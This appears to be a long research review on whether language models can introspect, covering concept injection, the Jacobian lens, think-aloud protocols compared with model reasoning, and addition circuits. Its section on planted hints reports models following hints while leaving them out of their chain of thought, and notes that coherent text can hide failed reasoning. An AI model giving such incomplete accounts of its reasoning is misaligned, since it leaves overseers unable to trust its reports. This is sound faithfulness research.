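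Plunkett's study has been called the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. It meets the first condition as long as the outsider sees only the question about weights. An outsider who can also collect the model's choices could estimate the weights by regression, as Plunkett and colleagues did. In 2025, Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, which requires a model's report to be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less. Whether the study meets the second condition is still unresolved, because the model's reports may come from stored facts.

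An earlier experiment by Binder and colleagues (2024) has a similar limitation. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and each model predicted its own answers better than other models could. But a model could do this by working out internally what it would answer and then identifying the property, which would not require it to represent anything about its own processing.

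### Classifiers that see only the input

Other researchers have tested introspection by having models predict labels computed from their own activations. In a 2025 experiment, Ji-An and colleagues used short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". Some of the actions were unethical. The researchers trained a probe on the model's activations for these sentences and sorted the sentences into two groups by how strongly the probe responded. They then gave the model a list of sentences with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

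Singh and colleagues point out that the model could have succeeded by noticing that one group of sentences was about bad behaviour. To test this, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe still found a direction in the activations, so a model with full access to its activations could in principle have predicted the groups, but the groups no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell almost to the level it would have reached by always naming the larger group, and the 70B version gave similar results.

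Ji-An and colleagues had also labelled sentences by their position along the directions in which the model's activations varied most, rather than by an ethical judgement. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the input alone, using the lists of numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The classifiers did as well as the model or better. The model may have used different cues, but its success is not evidence of privileged access, because the input was enough to predict the labels.

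They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models were given claims that contradicted what they had learned, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The researchers measured how strongly each answer was present in the model's activations, sorted the measurements into three levels and had the model predict the level. Llama 3 70B predicted the level correctly 46 percent of the time for the answer it had learned and 54 percent for the contradicting one. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" reached 50 and 55 percent, perhaps because the strength of a belief depends on how common the names are. The comparison is not quite even, because the classifier learned from 450 examples and the model from 30. But if the task required access to the model's beliefs, a classifier that was never given the contradiction should have done badly.

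With these controls, the models can still learn from examples which sentences or names go together. Singh and colleagues claim that researchers need to choose labels that cannot be predicted from the input, but they do not claim that every experiment of this type must fail.

### Concept injection and the "gaslight" condition

Jack Lindsey avoided this problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by changing the activations directly, so the input contained no clue. The prompt told Anthropic's Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their minds and would do so on some trials. On those trials, Lindsey added αv to the model's activations, where v is a list of numbers representing a concept and α sets the strength. Some models reported an injected thought on a fair number of these trials and rarely did so on trials without an injection.

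In this design, only the injection trials contain anything unusual, so a model that merely detects that something is odd will answer correctly every time it notices. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". They left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept, such as olives or Zurich, and had to bring it up constantly. A model that can tell when someone has altered its activations should not report an injection on these trials.

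Only Anthropic can alter the activations of the Claude models, so Singh and colleagues used models with public weights. Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between "injected" and "not injected", but both also labelled gaslight trials as injections. Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on none of the ordinary trials, 11 percent of the trials with an injection, and 48 percent of the gaslight trials.

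With only two answers available, a model might reasonably choose "injected" to describe a strange prompt, so the researchers added a third answer, "prompt manipulation". With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40 percent of real injections as injections and almost as many, 38 percent, as prompt manipulation. It classified 17 percent of gaslight trials as injections, 28 percent as prompt manipulation, and most of the rest as ordinary. The answers contain some information about what happened, since the model reported injections more than twice as often on injected trials as on gaslight ones. With a different wording, its answers were close to chance. Qwen3 32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

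Lindsey's result is still evidence that some models respond to a disturbance of their activations and can put this into words, with few false alarms on ordinary trials. It is unclear whether they recognise the disturbance as a change to their activations or only as something unusual. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models often detected an injection but could not identify the concept, and tended to guess common words. Training can greatly improve detection. Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to detect 95.5 percent of injections with no false alarms, though Singh and colleagues warn that such training may simply give the model a detector for this one task.

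### Looking for reportable states

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) started from global workspace theory, which seeks to explain which mental contents people can report. According to the theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work in parallel, and people cannot describe what these processes are doing. A small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where many processes can use it, including those that produce speech. The researchers looked for something similar in language models by searching for activations that a model is ready to put into words.

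#### How the Jacobian lens works

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures which words would become more likely if an activation changed slightly. For a single text, this effect can be written as a table of numbers called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 texts:

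J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. To read an activation, the method multiplies it by J_ℓ, rescales the result and converts it into word scores with the model's final step, which gives a ranked list of words.

The lens averages an activation's effects over many texts because some effects are specific to one text. In a question about a spider's legs, the activation for "spider" makes the model more likely to answer "8". In most other texts, it has nothing to do with 8 but may still make the model more likely to mention spiders. The average keeps this general effect, so the lens should show "spider".

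Each word in the model's vocabulary gets its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. They use the term "J-space" for the combinations that a few such directions can form. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the activations.

#### Testing reports and reasoning

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". After they swapped the direction for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". This result is not very surprising, because they had built the lens to find directions that make the model say particular words.

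The researchers also tested whether the part of a concept's representation outside the J-space affects the model's report. They recorded the activations that distinguished each concept from 100 others and split them into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part held only 6 to 7 percent of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the outside part, scaled to the same size.

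They also adapted Lindsey's experiment. They wrote the beginning of the model's response, a claim to have detected an injected thought, and let the model name the thought. When they had injected "lightning" while the model read the prompt, it usually named lightning. When they had injected nothing, its most likely answer was "elephant", which had also appeared in the lens during the prompt. So the report matched the contents of the J-space even though the claim of an injection was false. This version tests whether a model can name a concept, but provides little evidence about whether it can detect the injection.

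The lens also showed steps that the model never wrote down. When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answered "8", and "spider" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 such questions, swapping the unspoken step produced the corresponding new answer 70 percent of the time. These swaps took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to have used the step to reach the answer. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked only because directions like the one for "spider" already contained some of the answer.

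#### Information a model uses without reporting it

Some tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the passage's language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, so it must also have represented the language in some way that the swap did not affect.

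Models also track the length of a line to know when to start a new one. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a passage, no numbers for this length appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke lines.

This resembles Ericsson and Simon's account of what people can report, and it is a reason for caution when asking models for explanations. Asking about line length brought information into the J-space that had not been there while the model was just writing. The model answered correctly, but it drew on a representation that it had not been using to break lines.

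To test how much the model depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. The model could still classify sentiment and pick answers out of a text about as well as before. On questions with an unspoken step, the heaviest removal brought its accuracy close to zero, and it also became much worse at analogies and translation. Anthropic's description of this as a loss of higher-order cognitive functions is rather broad. The model kept much more of its ability at school mathematics if it could write out the steps, so it could still do some of the reasoning in writing.

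These results concern privileged access more than second-order computation. "Spider" in the J-space represents an animal, and a model can report it without representing that it is thinking of a spider. The closest thing to a second-order representation is "damn", which appeared in the lens when a model failed to follow an instruction to suppress a thought. The model may have been monitoring itself, but "damn" could also be a learned reaction to failure in general.

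#### What outside experts think

Anthropic invited comments from three groups of experts. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues all accept that the researchers found something important but differ on how closely it resembles a workspace. None is a hostile critic, and one group had influenced the experiments.

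Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the modern version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark and list many similarities to the brain, but also some differences. Estimates of human working memory are usually three or four items, far fewer than the 25 directions active in the J-space, although many of those directions are near-synonyms. The brain also keeps information active through loops between regions, whereas a language model processes each position in a single pass from first layer to last.

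They also suggested tests that psychologists use on people. In one that Gurnee and colleagues adapted, the model read about croissants and the Louvre and had to name either France or a different country. Removing "France" from the earlier J-space layers barely affected its ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. The model apparently needed the concept to avoid giving the obvious answer.

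Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long find strong evidence that models can report and reason with some representations much better than others. They are less sure that these representations belong to one system. Some might be available because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with fiction, with little connection between them. The J-lens would find both kinds, because it selects anything that affects later words. This selection may also partly explain why J-lens directions have wide influence.

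They also worry that a concept such as "sheepdog" may not have a direction of its own, because the lens has one direction for each word or word fragment the model can output. Numbers may be a problem too. In Gurnee's experiments, swapping number words often failed to change the answer, either because the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or because the lens does not capture them well. So, as with probes, finding no trace of a concept doesn't mean the model isn't using it.

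Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate steps, but he is not convinced of every detail that Gurnee and colleagues report about it. He takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain. He expects the J-lens to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses and to produce many false positives.

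## Thinking aloud: human protocols beside model reasoning text

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they reply, which researchers can read instead of asking the model to explain its answer afterwards. This text often looks like the transcript of a person thinking aloud, with false starts, checks and changes of plan. Psychologists have spent decades developing methods to record and analyse such transcripts. Researchers can use the same methods to compare people's reasoning with a model's step by step, although similar texts may come from very different computations.

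### How a think-aloud study works

In a think-aloud study, participants say whatever comes to mind while they solve a problem. The researchers record and transcribe the speech, split it into steps, and sort the steps by fixed rules, called a coding scheme. Usually at least two people code some of the same transcripts independently, to check whether the results depend on who did the coding.

Coding by hand is so slow that the classic studies often had only one or a few participants. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models do the coding, which let them run what they believe is the largest think-aloud experiment so far. Its 640 participants played the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24.

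The researchers told participants to try to say everything that went through their minds and did not ask for reasons, which fits Ericsson and Simon's advice. After two practice problems, participants had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Software checked the sound level every 20 seconds and prompted anyone who had gone quiet. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. After further exclusions, 4,947 recordings from 541 people remained.

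Speaking might change how people solve a problem, so another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud. They solved 53 percent of their problems, while people who thought aloud solved 49 percent of the same problems, a difference that could be due to chance. They were about seven seconds faster on average. Both groups found the same problems hard. This suggests that thinking aloud mainly slowed people down, though people using different methods could also find the same problems hard.

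### Coding speech as a search graph

Suppose a player who has the numbers 3, 6, 8 and 9 says, "Eight times three is twenty-four, but then I still have six and nine. Six times four is twenty-four too. Can I make a four? Nine minus eight is one, plus three is four. Yes, six times four."

Wurgaft and colleagues' scheme turns this into a graph. Each node is the set of numbers the player has available, and each edge is an operation that leads from one set to another. A subgoal is an edge that runs backwards, from 24 to the numbers the player wants to reach. The invented protocol has five edges:

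| What the player says | Edge in the graph |
|---|---|
| "Eight times three is twenty-four" | {3, 6, 8, 9} → {6, 9, 24} |
| "Can I make a four?" | {24} → {4, 6} (subgoal) |
| "Nine minus eight is one" | {3, 6, 8, 9} → {1, 3, 6} |
| "plus three is four" | {1, 3, 6} → {4, 6} |
| "six times four" | {4, 6} → {24} |

The player never mentions going back to the start. The coder infers it from the third edge, because the player had already used up the 8 in the first attempt and could only subtract it from 9 after abandoning that attempt.

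To compare two coders, the researchers counted the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into the other's. They divided this count by the larger number of nodes plus the larger number of edges, so that long protocols would not automatically produce more disagreement. The graph above has five nodes and five edges. If a second coder missed only the subgoal, the graphs would differ by one change, for a distance of 1 / (5 + 5) = 0.1. If the second coder also left out the failed first attempt, one more node and one more edge would be missing, and the distance would be 0.3.

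For the automated coding, a language model received instructions and ten coded examples, then wrote each graph as a short computer program. Software checked the graphs for impossible steps, such as using a number that was no longer available, and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times. Two of the researchers also coded 50 transcripts by hand. Their graphs agreed more with each other than with those from any of the seven language models tested. For the best models, however, the distances between human and model graphs overlapped considerably with those between the two researchers' graphs, and the researchers call the agreement moderate.

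The analysis used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it made the fewest detectable errors. The model coded all the transcripts in less than two hours for $74. The human coders each needed more than eight hours for their 50 transcripts, so one coder would have needed about 816 hours for the full set.

Coders can agree on a graph that is still incomplete. A participant may consider a step without saying it, and the coding scheme cannot represent some thoughts that people do express. Wurgaft and colleagues give the example of a player who says that some multiplication must be involved.

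### How people searched

People mostly worked forwards from the numbers they had. Only 9 percent of the trials contained a subgoal, and 58 percent of participants never set one. Most subgoals were pairs of factors, such as 4 and 6. Participants solved 65 percent of problems when they set one subgoal, 53 percent when they set none, and 47 percent when they set several.

Problems with an obvious pair of factors may both prompt a subgoal and be easier to solve, so the pattern does not establish that working backwards helps. The pattern was also weaker or not statistically significant when two other language models did the coding, although those models made more errors.

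The clearest result concerns problems that required division. Participants solved only 20 percent of these, compared with 59 percent of the others. Of the participants who failed such a problem, 47 percent had never tried dividing. They could hardly have given this as the reason they failed, because they had not thought of dividing. A record of the whole search can reveal such gaps, unlike an explanation given afterwards.

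Different people also tended to try the same short sequences of operations, far more often than a program making random moves did. This matters for interpretability because testing human strategies on a network requires strategies that many people share.

### One coding scheme for people and models

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) applies a single coding scheme to people and models. The scheme lists 28 elements of reasoning drawn from cognitive science. They include forward chaining (reasoning from known facts towards a goal), backward chaining (working from the goal to what it requires) and self-awareness, which includes judging one's own knowledge and abilities.

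In the experiment, 236 people thought aloud about 30 problems and produced 1,346 usable transcripts. Ten of the problems were calculations embedded in a story, ten asked for a diagnosis and a solution, and ten were open-ended cases. Fifteen language models each wrote one reasoning trace per problem. GPT-4.1 scored each element in every trace as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present).

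Longer traces tend to contain more elements, and the models' traces were longer (a median of 475 words, against 326 for people). The researchers therefore multiplied each score by log 368 / log w, where w is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the median length of all traces. This correction is mild, since a trace twice as long as the median keeps about 90 percent of its score.

The table shows the average corrected scores for eight of the elements and how much higher they were in correct traces than in incorrect ones.

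| Element | People | Models | Correct minus incorrect, people | Correct minus incorrect, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 | +0.79 | +0.17 |
| Steps in a deliberate order | 1.09 | 1.82 | +0.65 | +0.32 |
| Forward chaining | 1.11 | 1.69 | +0.86 | +0.54 |
| Checking a step | 0.41 | 0.67 | +0.24 | +0.58 |
| Backward chaining | 0.35 | 0.46 | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| Backtracking | 0.22 | 0.30 | −0.03 | +0.22 |
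| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | −0.06 | +0.33 |
| Awareness of the situation | 0.62 | 0.51 | −0.11 | −0.08 |

Of the 28 elements, 25 were more common in the models' traces. Li and colleagues note that people leave well-practised steps unsaid, which may explain part of the gap. Only self-awareness and awareness of the situation were more common in the human protocols. One problem describes a close friend who takes a day or two to answer messages. A participant said the delay hurt because prompt replies mattered to them, while a model analysed the case as an outside observer.

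Forward chaining, attention to relevant details and breaking a problem into parts were more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones, for both people and models. Since people and models differ in many other ways, these elements may reflect what the problems require of any solver. If so, finding them in a model's text is weak evidence that the model reasons like a person.

When people failed, their speech became much less coherent, and a larger share of it was about themselves, such as remarks that they were bad at this kind of problem. Models' failed traces contained much less checking but were almost as coherent as their successful ones. Li and colleagues suggest that models may produce consistent text by default, which would hide failed reasoning from readers.

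The study's measure of success may exaggerate this contrast. An answer counted as correct if GPT-4.1 rated it at least as good as a reference answer. For problems without a verifiable solution, the reference came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. By this standard, people were wrong in 836 of the 1,346 transcripts. Some of them may have had a reasonable solution but were marked wrong because they expressed it disjointedly, which would create a link between coherence and success in people.

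### Schoenfeld's episodes in model text

Alan Schoenfeld's scheme is coarser. He studied hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians solving problems aloud, and divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, exploring, implementing and verifying. Monitoring was added later. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds a category for giving the answer and applies the scheme to 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while working on 100 olympiad-level problems.

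GPT-5 labelled the sentences, and its label matched the human one on 86 percent of the 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled. Coders sometimes agree by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Here kappa was 0.83, which corresponds to a chance agreement of about 20 percent.

Exploration made up 9 to 14 percent of the text from the models that wrote out a long chain of thought, and less than 3 percent of the text from ordinary models. In a sample of 500 traces, correct solutions more often moved from exploration to monitoring or renewed analysis, while incorrect ones more often went straight to checking or answering. Incorrect solutions also contained more exploration overall.

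The study also gives a good reason not to read too much into such patterns. A small model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 divided its text among the episodes in much the same way, with 34 percent implementing (against 36 for DeepSeek-R1) and 27 percent analysing (against 31). A model can therefore pick up the structure of another reasoner's text by training on it. Language models also train on large amounts of human writing, so we would expect human-looking episodes in their text whether or not they compute anything in a human way.

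When a model imitates people directly, the differences can be obvious. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, used 630 utterances by ten students solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice student and produce the next thing the student would say. The model's text was longer and more coherent than the students' speech. After a student had said only "Two atoms", the model laid out a solution to the whole problem. Giving it more information about the problem made its text only slightly more similar to the students' words and widened the gap in coherence.

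GPT-4.1 also overestimated the students. They got about 36 percent of the steps right, but the model gave them an average 69 percent chance of success, or 83 percent when it had more information. Borchers and colleagues kept the instructions to the model minimal on purpose, so a more detailed prompt or training on real protocols might produce a better imitation.

### Planted hints

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers ask a model the same question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as "I think the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and this influence should appear in a faithful chain of thought. The test resembles the stocking experiment, with the hint in place of the stockings' position on the table.

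*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of this test, using questions that the model answers correctly without help and hints that suggest a wrong answer. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the suggested answer by chance. Another language model then checks whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint's influence. The score is the percentage of switched answers whose chain of thought does so. If 40 of 100 answers switch and 10 of those 40 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the score is 25 percent.

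In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on models that write long chains of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The models acknowledged some types of hint as little as 25 percent of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). *Lie to Me* (2026) reports much higher rates for models with public weights, but the overall rate was 69.7 percent when judged by one classifier and 82.6 percent when judged by another. The two classifiers differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Studies may therefore disagree partly because they count different things as an acknowledgement.

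*Lie to Me* also found that models mentioned hints more often in their chain of thought than in their answers to the user. So the chain of thought, though incomplete, contains information that the answer leaves out.

A model can learn to use a hint without learning to mention it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes models that practised arithmetic with hints, 75 percent of which were correct, so a model could get about that share of the answers right by copying. With ordinary training, the models increasingly followed wrong hints but rarely mentioned them. Four modified versions of the training made them mention hints far more often. How often a model mentions hints therefore depends on how it was trained, and researchers have to measure this again for new models.

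#### How often the model would have given that answer anyway

Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, which complicates the test. Some runs that end in B with the hint would have ended in B without it, so a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be accurate in those runs. Nisbett and Wilson had the same problem, because some of the students who named Tide would have named it anyway.

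With a model, researchers can at least measure how a hint affects the answers to a single question. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) runs three small models on the same questions up to 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each of three hints. Nobody could do this with a person, who would remember the question. The runs show how much a hint shifts the answers to each question, but not which individual runs it changed.

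A chain of thought that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but the steps it contains may still have contributed to the answer. Conversely, a model that mentions the hint may have used none of the other steps it wrote down. Researchers have to look at a model's activations to find out which steps it used.

### From protocols to predictions about activations

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) examines a resemblance between people's and models' mistakes. Participants chose endings for short everyday scenarios. When a coffee was on the table and someone turned on the stove, 79 percent of people correctly expected the coffee to get colder. When a stew was on the table instead, fewer than 1 percent expected it to get colder. Across the categories of scenario, the accuracy of 142 people correlated at 0.89 with the performance of Google's gemma-4-12b.

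The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible for this by studying attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They replaced a head's output with its output from a slightly different scenario and measured how much the model's answer changed. Some heads mattered more when the swap changed an irrelevant detail, such as coffee or stew, and others when it changed a relation that determined the right answer. Switching off the heads that responded to irrelevant details made the model's answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to the relation had less effect than switching off heads at random.

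This is good evidence that the model's human-like mistakes depend on its sensitivity to irrelevant details, and the test could easily have come out the other way. Studdiford and Lupyan think that people make these mistakes for a similar reason, but they could only observe people's answers.

Think-aloud protocols allow more specific predictions because they contain a sequence of steps. When the player in the Game of 24 sees that 6 and 9 are left over, they give up on 8 × 3. If a model searches the same way, then before it writes that it will try something else, its activations should indicate that the current path has failed. Changing that part of the activations should make the model continue on the failed path or abandon a good one.

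*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested part of this prediction and found a direction in a model's activations that caused backtracking when added to a version of the model trained to reason. The direction did not work simply by making words associated with backtracking more likely. However, it did not fully explain when the model backtracked, and it could represent general doubt rather than a dead end.

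*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) comes closer to the idea of a dead end by training probes along the chain of thought for "local reachability" (roughly, whether the model can still reach the right answer from its current step) and for whether the final answer will be correct. It also tries to steer the model's reasoning, and cautions that the direction a probe finds may not be the best one for steering. Such probes could also test Li and colleagues' suggestion that coherent text hides failed reasoning. If it does, a probe on the activations should detect failures that a text-only classifier would miss.

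A player who is really searching does not know the solution at the start. This leads to another prediction, that if a model's chain of thought is a search in this sense, its activations do not determine its answer before it writes the first step. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) sets out a test for yes-or-no questions. The test finds a direction that predicts the answer and adds it to the activations at increasing strength while the model writes its reasoning, then compares the result with that of adding random directions. If only the predictive direction reliably flips the answer, the model's early commitment to an answer probably influences its final one.

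Subgoals would be a natural next target. When the player asks "Can I make a four?", the 4 guides the search before any calculation has produced it. A researcher could look for the 4 in a model's activations at the corresponding point and replace it with an 8 from a run in which the model was trying to make 8 × 3. If the model uses the subgoal, it should start looking for ways to make 8. Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" for "ant" shows that this kind of intervention can work for an unspoken intermediate step, though the animal was a result the model had worked out, not a subgoal.

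All of these tests need controls for wording. Li, Fan and colleagues found that exploring sentences often contain words such as "maybe", so a probe for exploration might detect only those words. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) concludes that probes meant to identify the kind of reasoning can instead pick up the format of the task. A probe would be more convincing if it could predict that a model is about to backtrack or set a subgoal before the text gives any sign of it, on problems in a format absent from the probe's training data.

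## Column addition: testing the schoolbook method inside language models

Dead ends and subgoals in the Game of 24 are hard to define exactly. Column addition is easier, because people who learned it at school can all describe the same few steps, which translate directly into formulas. Several research groups have looked for these steps inside language models.

### The carry as a causal model

To turn "I carried the one" into a causal model, call the tens and ones digits of the first number a₁ and a₀, and those of the second number b₁ and b₀. The schoolbook method then has three rules:

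carry: c = ⌊(a₀ + b₀) / 10⌋

ones digit of the answer: (a₀ + b₀) mod 10

tens digit of the answer: (a₁ + b₁ + c) mod 10

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and "mod 10" keeps only the last digit. For 36 + 59, the ones add up to 15, so c is 1 and the ones digit is 5. The tens digit is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. If the tens add up to 10 or more, the answer also gets a hundreds digit. The same rules work for longer numbers, with each column's carry added to the column on its left.

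With these rules, changing only the carry in 36 + 59 from 1 to 0 leaves the ones digit at 5 but lowers the tens digit from 9 to 8. If a network adds this way, changing its carry should make it answer 85 instead of 95.

### What a swap should do

An interchange intervention takes the new carry from a second sum, so the network receives only values it would produce itself, rather than an arbitrary number it may never have processed.

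Suppose the first sum is 34 + 25 = 59, which needs no carry, and the second is 18 + 13 = 31, which does. Putting the second sum's carry into the first makes the tens digit 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the causal model gives 69. The researcher makes the matching swap in the network and checks whether it also answers 69. If the copied part of the activations holds something other than the carry, the answer should be different:

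| What the copied part holds | Answer to 34 + 25 after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 59 |
| The carry (1) | 69 |
| The tens digit of the answer (3) | 39 |
| The ones digit of the answer (1) | 51 |
| The sum of the ones digits (11) | 61 |
| The whole answer (31) | 31 |

Many pairs of sums make a much worse test because they can't distinguish the carry from the tens digit of the answer. For example, copying from 32 + 51 = 83 into 36 + 59 = 95 should give 85 whether the copied part holds the carry, which is 0 in the first sum, or the tens digit of the answer, which is 8.

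*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, runs such swaps on many pairs and counts how often the network's answer matches the causal model's. This share, called the interchange intervention accuracy, excludes sums that the network gets wrong without any intervention.

The researcher still has to decide which part of the activations to copy. The carry may be spread over many of the numbers in an activation, so researchers often use a method called distributed alignment search. It starts with random directions u₁ to u_k, all at right angles to each other, and changes the first run's activation h only along these directions:

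h_new = h_first + Σ (uᵢ · h_second − uᵢ · h_first) uᵢ

The method then uses many pairs of sums to adjust the directions until the network gives the causal model's answers as often as possible. The network does not change. Success on these training pairs is weak evidence, because the directions were adjusted to produce the answers the researcher predicted. They also have to work on new pairs.

### How networks add

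The schoolbook method best describes how small networks trained only to add do so. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) examines a one-layer transformer (the type of network used for language models). The network handled the columns in parallel, with separate steps for adding two digits and for detecting a carry from the column to the right. It performed poorly on rare sums in which a carry had to pass through columns whose digits added up to 9.

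Even small networks can learn methods that schools don't teach. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) points to networks that learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. One of them used a method based on waves. Later work found that several algorithms can solve the same task, so correct answers don't reveal which one a network used.

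#### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Large language models add numbers too, but they learned to do so alongside everything else. Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps along Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for 36 + 59. On the path for the rough size, features for adding something near 57 led to features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and then to a sum near 92. On the path for the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and then to a sum ending in 5.

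Together, the two paths determine the answer, because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need a separate carry, only an estimate that is less than 5 away from the correct sum. If the estimate were 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, so this method can produce the same mistake as forgetting to carry. Researchers therefore can't use such mistakes alone to tell the two methods apart.

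A researcher could tell them apart by copying only the estimate from 18 + 13 into 34 + 25. The network would then combine an estimate near 31 with a final digit of 9, and should answer 29 instead of 69.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the last-digit path with an intervention on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. The model apparently added 36 to a year ending in 9, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses this feature to find a last digit even when the text contains no plus sign.

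The researchers' description of the full method is less certain. The tracing relies on a simplified copy of the model that imperfectly reproduces the original's activations, so they treat the results as hypotheses about the original. They also chose to present cases in which the tracing worked.

The model's schoolbook explanation partly matches the tracing, which shows that the model combined the 6 and the 9 to get the 5. But the explanation leaves out the estimate and includes a carry that does not appear in the tracing. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process that rewarded right answers. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain their judgements. Asking the model how it adds therefore gives researchers little more than the schoolbook account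 they already had.

#### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose that language models add by another method. They studied three mid-sized models and found that these represent numbers on a kind of helix, which repeats at regular intervals as the numbers grow.

A network adding 36 and 59 on a helix could use a circle that repeats every 10, so that each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees. On this circle, the number 36 is three full turns plus 216 degrees, and 59 is five full turns plus 324 degrees. Adding 216 and 324 gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. Since 180 / 36 = 5, the last digit of the sum is 5. The extra full turn corresponds to the carry, but this circle doesn't record it. The network can get the size of the sum from circles that repeat less often and from the direction in which the helix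 extends.

This resembles the two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because one part of the representation gives the last digit and another gives the size. The network doesn't have to store a 0 or 1 and add it to the tens in either case.

#### Separate groups of neurons for each column

Other evidence is closer to the schoolbook method. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in only one column. For example, a neuron involved in the ones column should respond similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, because the ones digits are 7 and 1 in all three. The groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds overlapped little, but they were large. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, they together included an average of 60 percent of the neurons in the relevant part of each layer.

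The researchers then copied one group's activity from one sum to another. Copying the ones group from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578, for instance, should change the answer to 573. Across 200 pairs, the swaps in Llama 3 8B produced the predicted answer 51 percent of the time for the ones, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. Llama receives a number such as 347 as a single unit, so the separation into columns must happen inside the network.

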